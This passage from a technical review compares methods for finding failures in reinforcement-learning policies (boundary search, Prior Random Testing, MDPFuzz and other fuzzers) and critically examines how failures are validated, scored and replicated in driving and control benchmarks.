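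Tappler and colleagues tested policies for the game Super Mario Bros. with three sets of tests:

- **At the boundary.** The tester replays the solving path up to a boundary state and then hands control to the policy. The test fails if the policy reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps, which was 40 in the experiments.
- **Near the boundary.** The tester hands over control a few steps earlier or later on the same path.
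- **After other actions.** The tester goes back $k$ steps from the boundary state, tries every possible sequence of $k$ actions and hands over control after each one. With five actions and $k=3$, this makes 125 tests per boundary state.

Unlike most search methods, the first two sets guarantee that any failure is valid, provided the environment is deterministic. The solving path continues safely from each handover point, so success was possible. The third set lacks this guarantee because some action sequences may take the character into a state where failure is unavoidable.

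If the environment is random, the search has to repeat each action to see its different outcomes. When the least likely outcome has probability $p_{\min}$, Tappler and colleagues repeat the action

$$\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

times for a confidence level $c$. With $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $c=0.9$, this gives 22 repetitions. They state that this is enough to observe all possible states with 90% confidence, but the formula gives that confidence only for each outcome separately. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, 22 repetitions have only about a 30% chance of producing all ten.

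Boundary tests should find failures quickly if the policy's mistakes occur where a wrong action is irreversible. One well-trained Mario policy failed about 38% of the tests at the boundary. That figure doesn't measure its failure rate in normal play, because the search chose those states and the policy might never reach them. The search can also take a lot of computation. Mazouni and colleagues point out that the amount depends on how hard the task is to solve, and that the search may not find any boundary states.

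### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues assume that people who define a task usually know what makes it difficult. In their method, Prior Random Testing, the tester names the hardest value of each variable in advance. In Cart Pole, the hardest starts have the cart far from the centre and the pole leaning and moving fast. In MountainCar, the hardest start is near the bottom of the valley with no speed. A driving test is harder with more vehicles on the road, and a walking test is harder with larger obstacles.

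The method then places each new test at the point farthest from its nearest existing test. Suppose there is one variable between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is at 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest test, while the middle of the largest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from the nearest test. The test after that is at 0.5, because no other point is then as far from the existing tests.

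This rule favours the ends of the range. A point in the middle of a gap is only half the gap's width from its neighbours, whereas an untested endpoint is a full gap away. That suits Cart Pole, where the hardest values are at the ends. For MountainCar, the method swaps the ends and the middle by replacing each test $t$ with

$$F(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12-t & \text{if } t\le\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac32-t & \text{if } t>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

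The tests at 1 and 0.5 then become tests at 0.5 and 0, so the hardest value still comes first.

A confidence setting, $\lambda$, controls how closely the method keeps to these points. Lin and colleagues set it to 20. In the example, the first new test would then lie between 0.97 and 1 about 89% of the time, and a little below 0.97 the rest of the time.

With several variables, finding the emptiest point exactly is too slow, so the method sets one variable at a time. It finds the variable with the widest gap relative to its range and chooses a value in that gap. It then considers only the earlier tests with similar values of that variable, and repeats this for the remaining variables. The computation grows in proportion to the number of variables and the square of the number of tests.

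Spreading tests evenly helps only modestly by itself. If one interval of width $w$ contains all the failures, random testing needs $1/w$ tests on average to find it. Tests whose coverage never overlaps need about half as many. To reduce the number further, the tester has to guess which settings are hardest.

That guess becomes less precise as the number of variables grows. Four variables have 16 combinations of extreme values, and some are harder than others. A pole leaning and swinging to the right is harder to balance than one leaning right but swinging back. Lin and colleagues also tested a humanoid with 47 variables, which has about 140 trillion such combinations. They acknowledge that a policy may pass a hard test and fail an easier one, so the method then covers the rest of the range.

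Prior Random Testing does not use the results of earlier tests, so a tester can generate all the tests in advance and run many episodes in parallel. However, it also does not use the failures it finds to search for similar cases.

### Access and preparation

The methods differ in what the tester has to observe and how much work comes before the first guided test.

| Method | What the tester must observe or control | Preparation |
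|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | States and total reward | Random episodes, usually for two hours, plus extra episodes to measure sensitivity |
| CureFuzz | States and total reward | Random episodes, usually for two hours |
| SeqDivFuzz | States as the episode runs, with the ability to stop it | Reference sequences and a trained comparison network |
| Quality-diversity search | Total reward and the states or actions that the descriptor uses | A behaviour descriptor and a first batch of random episodes |
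| Generative testing | Final state | A trained diffusion model |
| Boundary-state search | Whether an action sequence succeeds or is unsafe, with the ability to replay it | A search for a solving path, which took a few minutes on a laptop for Mario |
| Prior Random Testing | Whether the episode failed | A judgement about the hardest value of each variable |

Lin and colleagues list generative testing as needing no access to states, but the tester must observe at least the final states to reward new ones.

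The episodes used for preparation matter most when failures are fairly common. Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 successful episodes each before testing began. If the policy fails once in 1,000 episodes, random testing has an 86% chance of finding a failure within 2,000 episodes, so it would often find one before the guided search started. For a policy that fails once in 110,000 episodes, the chance is only 1.8%. Preparation is then a small part of all the episodes run, but nearly all of the episodes in the pool are safe, and the search can only work if their rewards or states contain some clue about where the policy fails.

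## Which failures should count, and how methods are scored

A fuzzer that reports 300 crashes may have found 300 situations that no policy could survive, or the same fault 300 times. Testers have to decide which failures count before they can compare methods. A failure is worth reporting if the policy could have avoided it, if something like it could plausibly happen in operation, and if it doesn't repeat one already reported.

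### Could any behaviour have succeeded?

According to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), most studies do not consider whether the vehicle could have avoided the failure. Including unavoidable failures can greatly inflate the count. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) tested a lunar lander from states reached partly through random actions, and a separate search showed that at least half of the lander's failures were unavoidable.

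Under one definition, a state $s$ is a bug if the policy's chance of failure from there, $P_\pi(s)$, is higher than the lowest chance any policy could achieve, $P^*(s)$. This extends the idea of a valid failure to environments with randomness. But finding $P^*$ generally means solving the task perfectly.

Eniser and colleagues avoid this by comparing how the policy performs in two states, one easier than the other. "Easier" means that any way of succeeding from the harder state also works from the easier one. On a two-lane highway, for example, removing a car ahead makes the state easier. If the policy crashes more often without the car than with it, it must be driving badly without it, because it could have driven as if the car were still there. On their highway task, which was small enough to calculate the right answers, the comparison found an average of 553 out of 589 bugs.

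The comparison misses any fault that makes the policy fail equally often in both states. It can also raise false alarms, because the researchers estimated each chance of failure from only 50 runs and compared a state with up to 500 harder ones. If every state had the same unavoidable 50% risk of failure, a harder state would look safer by luck in nearly half of all comparisons, so 500 comparisons would almost certainly produce a false bug. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a later version that compares rewards and requires the easier state to do worse in every one of $N$ paired runs. With ten pairs, the chance of this happening by luck is at most 1 in 1,024 for each comparison.

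A faster version of the original test fixes the simulator's random numbers and compares single runs, so it can count bad luck as a bug. For example, a road might fork around a hill, with a rock equally likely to fall on either side after the car has chosen. If the car goes left and the rock falls left, going right would have succeeded, but no policy could have predicted that. This error was uncommon in the lunar lander tests, where 98% of the failures that the faster version reported were also bugs under the stricter definition.

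### Finding the action at fault

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, search directly for a safe alternative policy. They call a state safe if some policy would avoid failure from there whatever happened, and a bug if it is safe but the tested policy can fail from it.

That definition covers many states in which the policy did nothing wrong. If a car accelerates into a wall, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug. Jain and colleagues therefore define a fault as an action that the policy takes in a safe state and that can lead to an unsafe one. They find faults as follows:

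1. Record a run that ends in failure.
2. Work backwards from the end, checking whether each state is safe.
3. To check a state, try its possible actions in turn. An action is acceptable only if every outcome leads to a safe state. A loop that can continue forever without failure counts as safe.
4. Report each action that could take the policy from a safe state to an unsafe one.

The search found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. A run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure must contain a fault, so the other runs must have started in an unsafe state or been too hard for the search to settle.

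*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) shows that this search can take exponential time. In one family of tasks, 62 states are enough to make the search follow more than a billion paths. The paper's replacement avoids this problem and is about as fast on the original benchmarks.

Even a perfect search can give misleading answers, because the definition depends only on the worst case. If every action carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, no state is safe, and a policy that takes an action with a 50% chance of crashing has committed no fault. The definition also leaves out the policy's goal. A car that could have stayed parked was safe, so any journey with an unavoidable risk contains a fault. The search needs a model that lists every possible outcome of every action, which a physics simulator rarely provides.

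### Cheaper checks

Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded where the tested one had failed. This check takes about one extra episode per crash. In an environment without randomness, a success by the second policy proves that the failure was avoidable. With randomness, the second policy may have been lucky, as in the example of the falling rock, so a tester should repeat both runs.

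This check also discards avoidable failures that the two policies share. In Kang and colleagues' driving task, the tested policy failed in 7.2% of random tests and the second policy in 2.5%. If the second policy failed only where the tested one did, the check would discard about a third of the crashes that random testing found. A fuzzer that concentrates on hard situations could lose a larger share of its crashes. Some of the discarded crashes might reveal a weakness in how both policies were trained.

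Other checks rerun the last moments before a crash to see whether it was avoidable. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewind the simulation by the vehicle's minimum reaction time. They then either try different settings of the same driving planner or hand control to a policy that tries to minimise collision risk. Trying different settings can wrongly class a crash as unavoidable when the planner has a serious design flaw that no setting fixes. Like the braking calculation for the truck collisions, both checks can miss an earlier mistake, such as entering a blind bend too fast.

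*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a rule of thumb that counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the car had at least 5 metres of space to one side or enough room ahead to stop. The stopping distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/(2\times 6.5)+1.5$ metres, or about 19 metres at 15 metres per second. The rule is quick to apply, but it can count a collision as avoidable when another vehicle was about to enter the free space. With the same test generator and setup, about 40% of collisions were avoidable for one driving system and 84% for another, so the avoidable share depends on the system under test as well as the testing method.

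A regulator may set a lower standard than the best possible behaviour. A United Nations regulation requires automated lane-keeping systems not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) defines "preventable" as avoidable by a skilled and attentive human driver. Under this definition, a collision that only a machine could react to in time is a valid failure but does not break the rule.

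### How likely must a failure be?

De Gelder and Op den Camp also put a number on "foreseeable". For each type of traffic situation, they choose a range $R$ of parameters, such as speeds and distances, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[n]\,\big(1-P(x\in R)\big)=\varepsilon.$$

$\mathbb{E}[n]$ is how many times per hour the situation occurs, and $\varepsilon$ is the rate of events the tester is willing to treat as unforeseeable. If another car cuts in twice an hour and $\varepsilon$ is once in 10,000 hours, the range leaves out one cut-in in 20,000.

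The equation usually has many solutions, as de Gelder and Op den Camp note, so one tester could exclude the fastest cut-ins while another excludes the closest. How much is excluded in total also depends on how the tester divides traffic into types. Splitting cut-ins into 100 types and applying the same threshold to each would exclude events that together occur once in 100 hours.

When noise affects every step of an episode, testers usually measure how plausible it is by its log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities (or log-densities) of all the disturbances:

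$$\ell=\sum_t \log d(x_t\mid s_t).$$

The value means little on its own. Suppose a sensor makes 100 independent errors, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The most likely sequence, in which every error is zero, scores −92, but typical sequences score about −142, give or take 7. A sequence scoring −200 or below would occur less than once in a billion episodes.

A typical score does not guarantee plausible noise either. If every error is one standard deviation to the left, the sequence scores −142, which is typical. But the chance that 100 independent errors average at least one standard deviation to the left is about one in $10^{23}$. The log-likelihood depends on the size of these errors but not their direction. As with the truck's noise model, a real sensor could still have such a steady shift.

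A failure under extremely improbable noise may still reveal a real fault in the policy, but it is not evidence of a substantial risk unless similar noise occurs in operation. Testers should report the failure with its likelihood and the source of the noise model, but exclude it from any count meant to indicate risk.

### When are two crashes the same fault?

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as distinct if either the initial condition or the path differs. If a car hits a parked van from a start 20 metres away, and again from 20.1 metres, they would count two distinct crashes. They defend this rule with a similar example where the car misjudges the obstacle in one crash and reacts too slowly in the other. But the count is still two if the car brakes too late both times. A tester could reach any total by adding starts at 20.01 metres, 20.02 metres and so on.

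Grouping similar crashes is harder to exploit. Kang and colleagues also reduce each failing path to a few numbers and cluster the results. In a walking task, one method's roughly 12,000 unique crashes formed only about 13 clusters. However, clustering can merge distinct failures. The two van crashes would probably land in the same cluster even if they had different causes, because their paths are almost identical. The silhouette coefficient, which Kang and colleagues use to choose the number of clusters, is undefined for a single cluster, so a reported count of two may mean that all the crashes were alike.

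Finding the action at fault gets closer to the cause. If the car brakes too late in one run and steers towards the van in the other, the faults are clearly different. If it brakes too late in both, the two faulty states still differ by a few centimetres, so the tester has to decide how similar two faults must be to count as one.

Another test is to fix one crash and see whether the other disappears. This is practical for a planner with a few adjustable settings, because the tester can rerun the second crash with the setting that prevented the first. It is less conclusive for a neural network, because retraining can change behaviour everywhere, so the second crash might disappear for reasons unrelated to the first. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a walking policy on its crashes, they introduced new failures in 0.9% to 2% of a separate set of random tests.

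### The scores in use

The scores that researchers use to compare methods serve different aims of testing.

| Score | Definition | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected tests to first failure | Average number of episodes up to and including the first failure | Finding any failure |
| Unique crashes in a time budget | Number of distinct crashes found in a fixed time, such as 12 hours | Finding any failure, repeatedly |
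| Area under the discovery curve | Running total of unique crashes, added up over the testing time | Finding failures early |
| Mutations per crash | Average number of changes to an initial condition before it causes a crash | Finding any failure |
| Input diversity | How widely the initial conditions are spread | Sampling the range of failures, in part |
| Behaviour diversity | Number of clusters among the failing paths | Sampling the range of failures, in part |
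| Log-likelihood | Sum of the log-probabilities of the disturbances | Finding the most likely failure |
| Relative error | $\lvert\hat p-p\rvert/p$, the error in the estimated failure probability as a share of the true value | Estimating $p$ |

Under random testing, the standard deviation of a search's length is about equal to its mean, $1/p$, so the mean of 20 searches still has a standard error of about 22%. Some searches may also stop before they find anything. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, 19 of 20 searches reached the limit of 100,000 tests without a failure, so the reported average of about 96,000 is a lower bound.

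The area under the discovery curve is $\int_0^T N(t)\,dt$, where $N(t)$ is the number of unique crashes found by time $t$. In a 12-hour test, a crash found after two hours adds 10 to the score, while one found after 11 hours adds 1. Both this score and the simple crash count are only as meaningful as the rule for deciding which crashes are unique.

Mutations per crash is meant to remove the effect of computer speed, but it can leave out wasted tests. In Kang and colleagues' MountainCar experiments, three methods scored about one mutation per crash, although fewer than 1.5% of their tests crashed. The score apparently includes the mutations that led to each crash but leaves out the tests that didn't lead to one.

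Kang and colleagues measure input diversity by counting clusters among the initial conditions that caused crashes. Lin and colleagues instead estimate entropy, a measure of spread, from the distance between each test and its tenth-nearest neighbour. Their estimate includes safe tests, so a method could score well without finding any failures. None of these diversity scores shows whether failures appear in their natural proportions. Checking that requires a sample of real failures, as with the diffusion models.

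Relative error can be much larger for overestimates than for underestimates. An estimate of zero has an error of 100%, while an estimate ten times the true value has an error of 900%. For a safety decision, the estimate of zero may be much worse. So a tester should also report whether a method's estimates tend to be too high or too low, and whether the method misses whole kinds of failure, as a failure predictor can.

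### How the ranking can reverse

Three hypothetical methods test the same policy. Method A is an adversary that repeats one failure, Method B is a fast fuzzer, and Method C uses importance sampling over a wide range of situations. The table leaves out preparation.

| Score | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected tests to first failure | 20 | 200 | 600 |
| Time per test | 1 minute | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
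| Average time to first failure | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Unique crashes in 12 hours | 36 | 72 | 24 |
| Clusters of failing paths | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative error in $p$ | 90% | No estimate | 25% |

Method A is best by number of tests, and Method B is best by time and by number of crashes. Ranking the methods by behaviour diversity gives the exact reverse of the ranking by number of tests. Only Method C gives a usable estimate of $p$.

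Now suppose that training Method A's adversary takes 2,000 episodes of three seconds each. Method A then needs 2,020 episodes and two hours to find its first failure, which puts it last on both measures. If the trained adversary also works on other policies, it can be trained once and used for several searches. After 12 searches, Method A would have used fewer episodes in total than Method B, but it would always take more hours.

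In Lin and colleagues' MountainCar experiments, MDPFuzz found its first failure after 96 tests on average, compared with 444 for Prior Random Testing, but it took 4.7 seconds instead of 2.2. Simulating an episode took only about 5 milliseconds, so MDPFuzz spent most of its time on its own calculations. If each episode had taken longer than about 12 milliseconds, MDPFuzz would have been faster too. On a physical robot, where a test can take minutes, the number of tests matters far more than the time spent on calculations.

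Those 96 tests do not include the 2,000 preparatory episodes. For the humanoid, MDPFuzz's novelty calculation took about 553 seconds per episode. Preparing 2,000 episodes would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues switched off that part of the method.

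## Head-to-head results between testing methods

In one 2026 comparison, MDPFuzz found more crashes than four other fuzzers and random testing. In another 2026 comparison, MDPFuzz needed nearly five times as many tests as random testing to find its first failure on a pole-balancing task. Both results are plausible because the studies differed in what they counted, how reliable their policies were, and whether low reward signaled approaching failure. Two replications from 2024 also show that a bug or a setting in the test code can make one method appear better than the others.

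### MDPFuzz without its coverage model

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found 598 crashes across five models in 12-hour runs, and that it found fewer without its coverage model, which estimates whether a sequence of states is new. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested the claim about the coverage model, first with the released code and then with their own implementation.

The released code had two serious bugs in Coop Navi, a task in which several agents have to reach landmarks without colliding. First, the fuzzer's pool stored a reference to the live state instead of a copy of each initial condition. The live state changed as the episode ran, so the pool filled up with final states, and episodes that start from a final state are likely to be very short. Second, the code calculated the slightly altered copies needed to measure sensitivity but never ran episodes from them. In BipedalWalker,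 where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

Another problem with the comparison was that only one task's code included a version without coverage, and that version still calculated coverage before ignoring the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original experiments used such a version throughout. If so, the simpler version was as slow as the full method and lost the main benefit of its simplicity.

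After fixing the bugs, they ran both versions three times on each of the four original tasks. Each run lasted 12 hours, or 24 on the driving simulator CARLA. The version without coverage found more faults on every task except CARLA. On Coop Navi, the full method did better only when at least one bug remained, which suggests that the bugs were already there when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments. The reversal is partly due to speed, since on the three tasks where the version without coverage found more faults, it ran as many tests in under six hours as the full method ran in 12.

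To remove the effect of speed, Mazouni and Gotlieb gave each method 5,000 tests in their own implementation. They used seven tasks, with five repeats each, or three for CARLA. The version without coverage found 175% more faults on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and 33% more on CARLA. The two versions performed about equally on the other five tasks. Calculating coverage more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow.

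Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three novelty thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two settings, and none made coverage worthwhile, so poor settings do not seem to be the reason. Changing the threshold hardly affected which sequences counted as new because most coverage values were close to either zero or infinity.

Both versions found more faults than random testing on six of the seven tasks. All three methods tied on the seventh, Lunar Lander. Its policy failed in only about 0.5% of tests, which made it the hardest to test in the study. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the policy's failures with 4 million evenly spaced tests and found that the failures were clustered. They had expected a guided search to do well when failures are clustered, and they did not explain the tie.

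### A baseline that missed collisions

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) introduced MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that changes the traffic and weather around a self-driving car. In the original experiments, MORLOT caused the car to violate more safety requirements than random testing did.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated those experiments in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives in CARLA. At each step, the adversary could slightly adjust the speed or steering of the car in front, move a pedestrian or change the weather to try to make TransFuser break any of six requirements, such as staying in its lane and not hitting other vehicles. Each method ran 20 times on each of three routes, for four hours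 per run.

They traced the reported advantage to a setting in the code. By default, the software detected collisions with the simulator's sensors for MORLOT, but from the distance between objects' centres for random testing. Two cars can touch while their centres are some way apart, so the software missed many of the collisions in random testing. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

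| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, with sensors | Random testing, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When both methods had sensors, there was no statistically significant difference in the share of requirements they broke. MORLOT had apparently learned very little. It stored its experience in a table with a separate row for every exact state. Each state combined 19 variables, many of them continuous, so MORLOT almost never met the same state twice and could rarely reuse what it had learned. It also always pursued the unbroken requirement that had the highest current reward. After breaking the easy ones, it usually spent the remaining time trying to make the car hit a fixed object such as a traffic sign, which did not happen in any run.

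Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network and gave the adversary one goal, a collision with the car in front. Compared with random testing, this adversary caused about twice as many collisions on the straight and right-turn routes but fewer on the left-turn route. A table-based adversary with the same goal did no better than random testing on any route, so simplifying the goal was not enough by itself.

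The adversary earned a small reward for bringing the two cars closer together and a very large one for a collision. On the right-turn route, steering to close the gap also drove the front car into obstacles, where it blocked the lane and caused collisions. On the left-turn route, most collisions happened after the front car went straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend. Random steering adjustments tended to cancel out and keep the car going straight, so random testing found about 11 collisions per run on this route, versus one or fewer on the others. Steering to close the gap turned the car off this straight path, which was the easiest way to cause a collision.

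The redesigned adversary was less successful with other goals. When it tried to make the car leave its lane, it did not differ significantly from random testing on any route. When it tried to cause a collision with a pedestrian, it did significantly worse than random testing on two routes and better on the third, though that difference narrowly missed significance. Across three goals and three routes, it had two significant wins, three significant losses and four results with no significant difference.

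### Crashes found in 12 hours

Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing on MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA. In 1,000 preliminary random tests, the three policies failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time. Each method ran for 12 hours, with five repeats. The table shows the average number of unique crashes that passed the validity check and the number of tests used for the BipedalWalker results.

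| Method | MountainCar crashes | CARLA crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | BipedalWalker tests | BipedalWalker crashes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 291 | 11,945 | 359,301 | 3.3 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 157 | 8,026 | 444,764 | 1.8 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 195 | 7,330 | 131,919 | 5.6 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 188 | 1,050 | 100,906 | 1.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 140 | 1,000 | 87,379 | 1.1 |
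| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 77 | 97 | 7,413 | 1.3 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments, and random testing came second in two of them. Much of the difference comes from speed. A BipedalWalker test takes about a tenth of a second, so a method that takes even one second to choose each test runs far fewer tests. SeqDivFuzz ran one-sixtieth as many tests as random testing. If it had run as many and its crash rate stayed the same, it would have found about 5,900 crashes instead of 97, which is still fewer than random testing found.

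Quality-diversity search had the highest crash rate on BipedalWalker, three times that of random testing, but it ran less than a third as many tests, so it found fewer crashes. The ranking would change if each test were slow, and on a physical robot quality-diversity search might have come first. But its crash rate is an average over a long search and could be much lower at the start.

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also ran out of initial conditions to try, within four hours on MountainCar and eight hours on BipedalWalker. Kang and colleagues gave every fuzzer exactly 1,000 initial conditions to start from, and on BipedalWalker CureFuzz found 1,000 crashes with almost no variation between repeats. That total may therefore reflect a rule that retires an initial condition once it has led to a crash, rather than how many failures CureFuzz could find.

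MDPFuzz's lead over random testing is convincing on BipedalWalker but less so elsewhere. On MountainCar, it found only 2% more crashes, which is close to the variation between repeats. On CARLA, it led by 134 crashes, but its standard deviation was 55% of its average, which gives a standard error of about 72 crashes. Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes critical in complex environments, and cite how quality-diversity search rose to second place on CARLA. But quality-diversity search led random testing there by only 38 crashes, with a standard error of about 60, so its ranking could easily be due to chance.

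MDPFuzz's overall lead was reported as statistically significant. With five repeats, the usual two-sided version of the significance test cannot reach the 5% threshold in any one environment, because even five wins out of five give a p-value of 6.25%. The result must therefore combine environments, so it does not establish a lead on CARLA alone.

### Do different methods find different failures?

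MDPFuzz found more crashes, but not a wider variety of them. Its failing paths on BipedalWalker formed an average of 13.0 clusters, compared with 15.8 for random testing and 16.4 for quality-diversity search. On CARLA, it had 2.0 clusters, while random testing had 6.2 and G-Model had 10.4. This suggests that once MDPFuzz found a way to crash the car, it mostly kept finding variations of that crash.

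Kang and colleagues write that SeqDivFuzz found the most varied crash behaviour on BipedalWalker, with a score of 8, but their results table lists that score under initial conditions. Its failing paths formed 2.0 clusters, so the crashes started from varied terrain but ended in similar ways. With only 97 crashes, SeqDivFuzz also had fewer chances to find rare kinds of failure than methods with thousands.

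The initial conditions that caused crashes barely overlapped between methods. Kang and colleagues infer that each fuzzer explores a different region, and recommend combining them. The low overlap is weak evidence for this if the comparison counted only exact matches. BipedalWalker has 15 continuous variables, so two runs of random testing would hardly ever choose the same values, even if both found every kind of failure. A better test would be to cluster the crashes from all methods together and check which clusters each method reached.

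Another of their experiments suggests that the crashes found by different methods have something in common. They trained a classifier on one method's crashes to recognise the last 25 steps before a fall, and it was 93% to 100% accurate on crashes from the other methods. But the classifier only had to distinguish a robot about to fall from one walking normally, so it may have recognised the loss of balance that comes before most falls, whatever the cause.

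### Retraining on the crashes

Pang and colleagues reported that repairing models with MDPFuzz's findings removed 79% of crashes without reducing accuracy. Kang and colleagues tried a similar repair on BipedalWalker. They trained the policy further on 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 ordinary steps, giving each crash step ten times the weight of an ordinary one. Then they ran every fuzzer for another 12 hours.

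The table shows the change in the number of crashes that three testers found after each repair. The last column gives the failure rate on a separate set of 1,000 random tests, which was 1.6% before retraining.

| Source of crashes for retraining | Same method | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | −42% | +15% | +31% | 1.9% |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% | 1.3% |
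| G-Model | −14% | +28% | +15% | 1.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% | 1.6% |
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | −25% | 2.6% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | +26% | 1.7% |

Testing a repaired policy with the same method that found the crashes used to repair it can be very misleading. After the policy trained on crashes found by quality-diversity search, that method found 42% fewer crashes, but random testing and MDPFuzz both found more than before. The policy had improved in the kinds of situation that quality-diversity search tends to find and become worse in others.

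SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes, but training on them gave the most consistent improvement, with all six methods finding fewer crashes afterward. Kang and colleagues credit SeqDivFuzz's removal of near-duplicates. The reduction ranged from 2% with CureFuzz as the tester to 80% with quality-diversity search, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 17.5%.

The failure rates in the last column are too uncertain to show which repair was best. A rate of 1.6% in 1,000 tests is only 16 failures, so a change of three or four could be chance. After the repair with MDPFuzz's crashes, the policy failed 13 times, because the repair fixed about 12 old failures but introduced nine new ones. For a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes, detecting such changes would take far more than 1,000 tests.

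### Tests to the first failure

Lin and colleagues used more reliable policies and stopped each search at its first failure. For each of four tasks, they trained policies until one failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. They then ran each of six methods, including their own Prior Random Testing, 20 times on each policy. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure.

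| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

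Prior Random Testing needed the fewest tests on every task except Mountain Car, and took the least time on all four. Its advantage over random testing was statistically significant on all four tasks. On Humanoid, its advantages over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search were not significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.17), but it was more consistent than either. Its longest search there took 1,461 tests, compared with almost 8,000 for the other two methods.

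The random-testing averages are noisy too. Humanoid's failure rate of 112 in 100,000 implies an average of about 890 tests to the first failure, but the measured average was 1,261. Prior Random Testing saves 58% of the tests relative to the measured average and about 41% relative to the implied one. On the other three tasks, it saves around 75% or more by either calculation.

Prior Random Testing was nearly eight times as fast as random testing on Cart Pole, but most of that saving probably comes from information about the task that Lin and colleagues built into the method. Spreading tests evenly can only roughly halve the number needed to find a single block of failures. Lin and colleagues also set the method to begin with the most extreme starts, and Cart Pole's failures were near one edge of the range. The other methods did not use this information. A comparison with random tests drawn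 from the same hard region would be fairer and would show how much the spacing rule adds.

The range of initial conditions may also have helped Prior Random Testing. Lin and colleagues changed this range in three of the four tasks. If a policy was trained on a narrower range than the one used for testing, its failures would tend to lie towards the edges, which Prior Random Testing tests first on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

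Even so, human testers often know what makes a task hard, and their guess doesn't have to be exact. In Mountain Car, the researchers named a position of −0.5 with no speed as the hardest start. The failures clustered around −0.3, but the method still needed only a fifth as many tests as random testing. Policies trained with other learning algorithms on three of the tasks also had blocks of failures in the expected regions. They had isolated failures elsewhere too, which a guess about difficulty does not help to find.

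### When reward helps the search

Lin and colleagues mapped the reward from thousands of initial conditions on each task. The maps help explain why MDPFuzz was 23 times as fast as random testing on Mountain Car but almost five times slower on Cart Pole.

In Mountain Car, the policy loses one point for every step it takes to reach the flag. From starting states where it nearly fails, it takes many steps and earns a low reward. These states surround the ones where it fails, so a search that keeps moving towards lower reward ends up at the failures.

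In Cart Pole, rewards give no such warning because they are the same for every successful episode. MDPFuzz still makes small changes to initial conditions in its pool. Its tests were more clustered than random ones, so the same number of tests covered less of the range. This probably explains why it did worse than random testing rather than about the same.

In Lunar Lander, low reward can be a poor guide to failures, because some safe starts in the middle of the range earn low rewards while the failures lie towards one corner. MDPFuzz ran many of its tests in the middle and needed slightly more tests than random testing. A similar pattern could explain the tie that Mazouni and Gotlieb found on the same task, although they tested a different policy.

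Results on Humanoid were mixed. Some failures were close to starting states with middling rewards, but others were surrounded by high-reward ones. MDPFuzz found failures quickly in some runs and slowly in others, and on average it matched random testing.

These differences matter more than the failure rate alone. MDPFuzz did best on Mountain Car, even though failures were rarest there of the four tasks. Rarity can still make the search harder, because as a policy improves, more of its episodes may earn close to the maximum reward, leaving smaller differences to guide the search. A tester could check for this in advance by running a few hundred random episodes and seeing whether the rewards of the successful ones vary at all. A reward that doesn't vary can't guide the search towards failures, though one that varies may not either, as Lunar Lander shows.

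### Why the rankings disagree

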